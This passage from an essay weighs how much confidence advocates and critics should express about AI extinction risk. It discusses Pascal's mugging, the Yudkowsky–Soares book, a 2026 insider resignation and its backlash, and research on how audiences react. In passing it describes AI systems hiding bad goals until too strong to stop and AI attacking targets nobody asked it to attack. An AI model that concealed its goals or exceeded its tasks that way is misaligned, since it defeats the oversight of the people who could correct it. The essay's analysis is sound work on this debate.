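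Finally, some critics object that tiny chances of vast losses could justify anything. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands a man's wallet and promises him an astronomically large reward. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, he can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Bostrom's 2003 calculation can be abused in the same way. If cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, cutting it by a millionth of a point is worth ten years, so an advocate could demand a ten-year halt for a reduction that nobody could ever detect.

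Ignoring all very small probabilities would prevent this, but a government that did so would reject each of a thousand safety rules that cut the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, even though together they would cut it by a whole point. A better rule is to require evidence that a policy lowers the risk at all. If the claimed effect is a millionth of a point, nobody can tell whether a halt makes extinction less likely or more likely, and an opponent could claim an equally tiny effect in the other direction. Yudkowsky and Soares, at least, are not relying on tiny chances. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, and people routinely buy insurance against less likely disasters.

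## Choosing how much confidence to express

Two people can agree about the risk, the best policy and its drawbacks, yet sound very different in their confidence. One says that AI will kill everyone unless governments stop it, and the other says that it might. Evidence may or may not justify how confident a speaker is, but she chooses how confident to sound through her words, her tone and what she leaves out. Listeners who cannot check the argument often have little besides that displayed confidence to judge it by.

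The scenario *AI 2027* takes its title from the year its authors thought most likely, but Pinker notes that their median estimates were "somewhat longer". The title and the medians are consistent, because a year can be the most likely one with a probability of only 20% if the other 80% is spread over many later years. But a reader who saw only the title would think the authors expected superintelligence sooner than they did.

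A speaker can reasonably keep her estimate of the risk to herself when she signs a joint statement or argues openly as an advocate, just as nobody expects a defence lawyer to announce the chance that her client is guilty. She can also be much firmer about what to do than about what will happen. A mayor who thinks a hurricane has a 20% chance of hitting her city can tell everyone to leave at once, but if she tells them it will hit, she is claiming far more than she believes. A good test is whether listeners who later learned her real estimate would feel misled.

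### The case for saying it plainly

When Scott Alexander was deciding which AI safety groups to fund, he asked MIRI what it could offer that better-connected groups could not. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that MIRI answered "moral clarity". He describes most people in the field, including himself, as unsure and looking for the least bad gradual improvements. MIRI thinks such improvements are hopelessly inadequate, like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

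Alexander adds that both sides say what they believe, and that each also thinks its own tone is better publicity. The moderates expect caution to keep them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI expects a public tired of carefully tested messages to respond to a clear one. Each side would like its preferred tone to be the one that works, so neither side's opinion about persuasion is worth much without evidence.

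On the book's website, Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, answers people who would rather talk about lost jobs, terrorists using chatbots or the water that data centres consume. He gives four reasons for talking about extinction directly:

- People notice when someone argues from a worry she considers secondary, and they stop trusting her.
- Politicians respond better to the direct version. At one dinner, guests raised AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping out humanity within three years.
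- Measures against faked videos or terrorism would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.
- There may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar worries to extinction.

These are good reasons to mention extinction, but they do not justify sounding certain about it. Soares is arguing against hiding the subject, and a speaker can discuss extinction openly while putting its probability at 10 to 50%. His point about honesty even counts against sounding certain when the speaker is not. If he and Yudkowsky are about 95% sure, their title is close to what they believe, but a supporter who puts the risk at 20% misleads people by repeating it.

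His evidence about politicians comes from meetings he attended, and officials who accept such invitations are probably more open to the subject than others. He admits that he and Yudkowsky have no expertise in politics. The website also quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre. Shanahan doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction, but he says his doubt may be "a failure of imagination" and thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration. A blunt book can therefore win some support from a reader who doubts its main claim. But authors don't collect endorsements from people put off by the title, so we can't tell from a page of praise how many there were.

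### When the certainty is unearned

Some people who accept the danger still object to the tone. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor calls the first part of the book essential reading for anyone who isn't at least mildly worried about AI, but describes the book as "implausibly certain of doom". He finds its arguments relatively weak where they depart furthest from mainstream experts. He also thinks the authors hardly need those arguments, because reporting what people at AI companies believe would be alarming enough.

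Unnecessary certainty gives critics an easier target. Someone who shows that an estimate of 99% is too high may think, or let her audience think, that she has also refuted an estimate of 20%. Exaggeration can also erode trust that speakers will need later. The same reviewer recalls that news media had overstated the danger of ordinary storms so often that viewers struggled to take accurate forecasts of Hurricane Katrina seriously.

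A speaker who keeps turning "probably" into "will" is likely to be proved wrong at least once. Suppose she makes five unrelated predictions about AI, each with a 60% chance of coming true, and states them all as certain. The chance that all five come true is only about 8%. If she had said "60%" each time, her listeners would have had reason to expect about two failures.

Pinker objects more broadly to predictions of doom. The subtitle of his September letter to Alexander says that AI's dangers are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive". He had already argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that such predictions have a poor record, compete for limited money and attention, and may make people fatalistic if they are constant. He cited a 2013 survey in which most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after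 themselves and those they love.

That survey is weak evidence that warnings cause fatalism, because gloomy people may be more likely to agree with both statements. The blog post *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) replies to the rest of the argument. It accepts that resources are limited but points out that whether AI deserves some of them depends on whether the risk is serious, which is the question in dispute. It also argues that a careful case for AI safety can acknowledge both AI's potential and the small size of the risk. Pinker's objection therefore applies better to how some people talk about extinction than to the subject itself.

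Sceptics can be overconfident too. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) tells Fortune's readers that humanity's death "is not coming" and that the most magical age in history is arriving instead. His claim is as unqualified as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and even the median superforecaster put the risk above zero.

### The September resignation

The seven short posts in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September show how one message can combine different levels of confidence. They contained several kinds of claim, and he was in a much better position to make some than others.

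| What Coxon wrote | Kind of claim | How well placed he was to make it |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Report of what colleagues think | Well placed, though he could not speak for all of them |
| OpenAI and Anthropic are racing towards superintelligence and acting irresponsibly | Observation mixed with judgement | Well placed on the race; others can judge the responsibility for themselves |
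| AI will soon be able to "hack anything" and transform any field overnight | Forecast, stated flatly | An informed guess |
| "No other human activity poses this level of danger" | Comparison with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and everything else | No better placed than many outsiders |

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, makes a similar distinction. He values Coxon's posts as testimony about what people inside the companies think, but considers other parts of them speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. He complains that journalists rarely separate the two. He also thinks the constant attention to the end of the world has made it harder to deal with AI's real harms.

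Evan Hubinger's reply was just as alarming but easier to assess, because it gave a probability and a time span. According to Stanciuc, he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger is in an excellent position to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and a reader can believe him about that without accepting his probability.

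The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The blogger paddo writes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that they had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn. Dario Amodei, whose company Jacob Coxon had just left, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

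The opposition was just as forceful. President Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over", according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. Prominent figures in the administration also attacked effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compared the alarm to the panic over the pandemic. Alexander had used the pandemic to make the opposite point, because in early 2020 the media kept reassuring people that worry about the virus was speculative, and they were unprepared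 when it arrived.

Others attacked Coxon personally. Marcus, who disagrees with much of what Coxon said, defended him against false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported suggestion that he was a Democratic operative. Neither his time at Anthropic nor any political ties would show whether he was right about AI.

It is unclear whether blunt language caused both the attention and the backlash, because the posts appeared a few weeks after the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face and a few days before Amodei's essay, and they came from an insider who had just given up his job. A more cautious resignation letter might have done as well, or it might have gone unread.

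### Suspicion of motives

Many critics respond to warnings about extinction by asking who profits from them. A product that might destroy humanity sounds powerful, so the warning can also serve as advertising (Serazio, 2026, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). Messer puts it more crudely: "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Some suspect companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that only large companies can meet.

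In his essay on the supposed corporate plot, Alexander answers that independent experts are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio was never part of a major AI company. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticise it, and Coxon probably gave up millions.

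Alexander also shows that Amodei was worried before he had anything to sell. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate. He hired an ethics adviser, who proposed a coalition of laboratories. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

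This is strong evidence against the theory that executives invented the danger to make money. Trump raised another problem with it, apparently without meaning to, when he asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies.

Giving up money is better evidence of sincerity than an executive's speech because insincere people are less likely to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher believes his own warnings. If 5% of sincere researchers would resign and lose millions, but only 0.5% of insincere ones would, his resignation should raise that to about 91%. But the resignation is much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

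In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball makes a version of the charge that doesn't depend on anyone lying. He argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, so successfully that the men now seem to believe it themselves. He objects that journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they build the technology, and asked too little about where their ideas came from.

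Sacrifices don't refute this theory, because a true believer would make them too. Worry from people outside the industry is better evidence, but even they could have absorbed its assumptions. Ball is right that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on extinction, but he overreaches when he says the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the probabilities. A critic who correctly explains why engineers find a story attractive still has to show that the story is false.

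Dave Karpf instead criticizes the remedy. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public, and that every part of Amodei's September plan would benefit Anthropic. For example, Karpf expects outside evaluators to apply for jobs at the company if they earn far less than the engineers beside them, and to depend on people with a stake in its success if they earn as much. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

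Karpf's suspicion is more useful than the theory of a plot because it identifies something a legislator can change. A law could require the government to choose and pay the evaluators, and could bar them from joining the company for several years. Amodei's later proposal for a federal agency partly answers Karpf's complaint about self-policing. A sincere person can still favour rules that suit his company, so a reader can trust Amodei's account of the danger more than his choice of remedy.

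Money is also behind some of the opposition. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. He sorted the attacks into nine types, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", and found that each had long existed but rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to political groups linked to the AI industry, or to Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that funds some of those groups.

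Johnston searched for accounts that were spreading these attacks, so his sample cannot show how many critics overall have ties to the industry. Many people reacting separately to the same news would also produce a simultaneous rise. He found several prominent critics with no known links to the industry, and he acknowledges that wealthy donors pay for much of the campaigning on the other side. His evidence shows that some of the backlash serves commercial interests, but not that the critics' arguments are wrong.

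People also have motives unrelated to money. Alexander suspects that many reject the danger because accepting it would change everything, and the evidence is not obvious enough to force them to. He imagines that a sceptic might say Alexander believes in the danger because he learned about AI in his twenties, when everyone needs a crusade, and that now he is older he gives other predicted disasters, such as falling sperm counts, only a quick look. Both explanations are plausible, which is a good reason not to rely on either. If we can invent a motive for anyone, finding one does little to show whether their belief is true.

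The exchange between Alexander and Pinker shows how arguments about character can displace discussion of the subject. Alexander called some of Pinker's writing "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because duels were illegal. Pinker apologised for any offence but stood by the word "preposterous". Robbins points out in her satire that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it.

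### What is known about how audiences react

Advocates on all sides confidently predict what will persuade the public, but they have little evidence. According to Johnston, polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI gained more importance in the public's mind in one week of September 2026 than in the whole previous year. This rise in attention cannot show how many people now expected extinction or wanted a pause, or whether they were responding to Coxon's tone, his resignation or the other news about AI.

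Polls about AI in general are even less informative about extinction. Alexander wrote in 2025 that more than two thirds of Americans with an opinion were against AI, but for many reasons, including lost jobs, cheating students and the wealth of its owners. Questions that mention extinction also need care, because many ask how concerned people are, and someone can honestly say she is very concerned about extinction while giving it a 2% chance.

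Experiments are better at separating the effect of a message from the effect of other news. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, although a few headlines in a survey are a much weaker influence than years of news coverage.

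Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested in 2020 whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in a speaker. In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, they presented facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming with or without a statement of their uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words instead of numbers. If the same is true of AI, an advocate loses little trust by saying "10 to 50%" and may lose more by saying "possibly".

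Neither team compared a flat prediction of extinction with a range for the same risk, and neither measured whether people's support for a pause or a treaty changed. An experimenter could do both by giving similar groups different versions of one warning, then checking months later, after some of the speaker's smaller predictions had failed, which groups still trusted him. Until someone does this, the claim that certainty wins more support, or that it drives people away, is mostly a guess and a poor reason to say something one doesn't believe.

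### Two statements rewritten

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is short, memorable and more certain than the published argument justifies. Someone who finds the argument serious but incomplete could say this instead (the probabilities in both rewritten statements are invented):

> If anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, I think there is a 10 to 50% chance that it kills everyone. My main reason is that training does not reliably give AI the goals its makers want, and a system with bad goals might hide them until it was too strong to stop. I want the United States and China to halt the largest training runs until independent researchers agree on a way to check a system's goals. The worst consequence of a halt is that people who are ill now may die waiting for cures that AI would have brought sooner.

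Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably replace the range with a much higher one, and they should if they believe it. A critic could still see from the other sentences what she has to dispute. She might accept the range and reject the treaty, or accept both but think the treaty would require too much sacrifice.

Evasive statements have the opposite fault. Suppose an official says, "AI offers great opportunities but also raises serious long-term questions that deserve a balanced conversation." Hardly anyone could disagree, and nobody could tell how she would vote. If she thinks the risk is small but worth some effort to reduce, she could say:

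> If companies keep building more capable AI and no new law restrains them, I think there is a 1 to 5% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050. My main reason is that AI systems have already attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, although I expect developers to correct most such faults before they become deadly. I support a law that gives outside evaluators access to AI companies and makes each company wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next. The worst drawback is that Chinese companies might use the delay to catch up.

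Both statements are too long for a placard or a television interview. A speaker with time for only one sentence could say, "It might kill everyone, so nobody should build it yet." This leaves out the numbers but is still honest, because it is firm about the policy and tentative about the danger.
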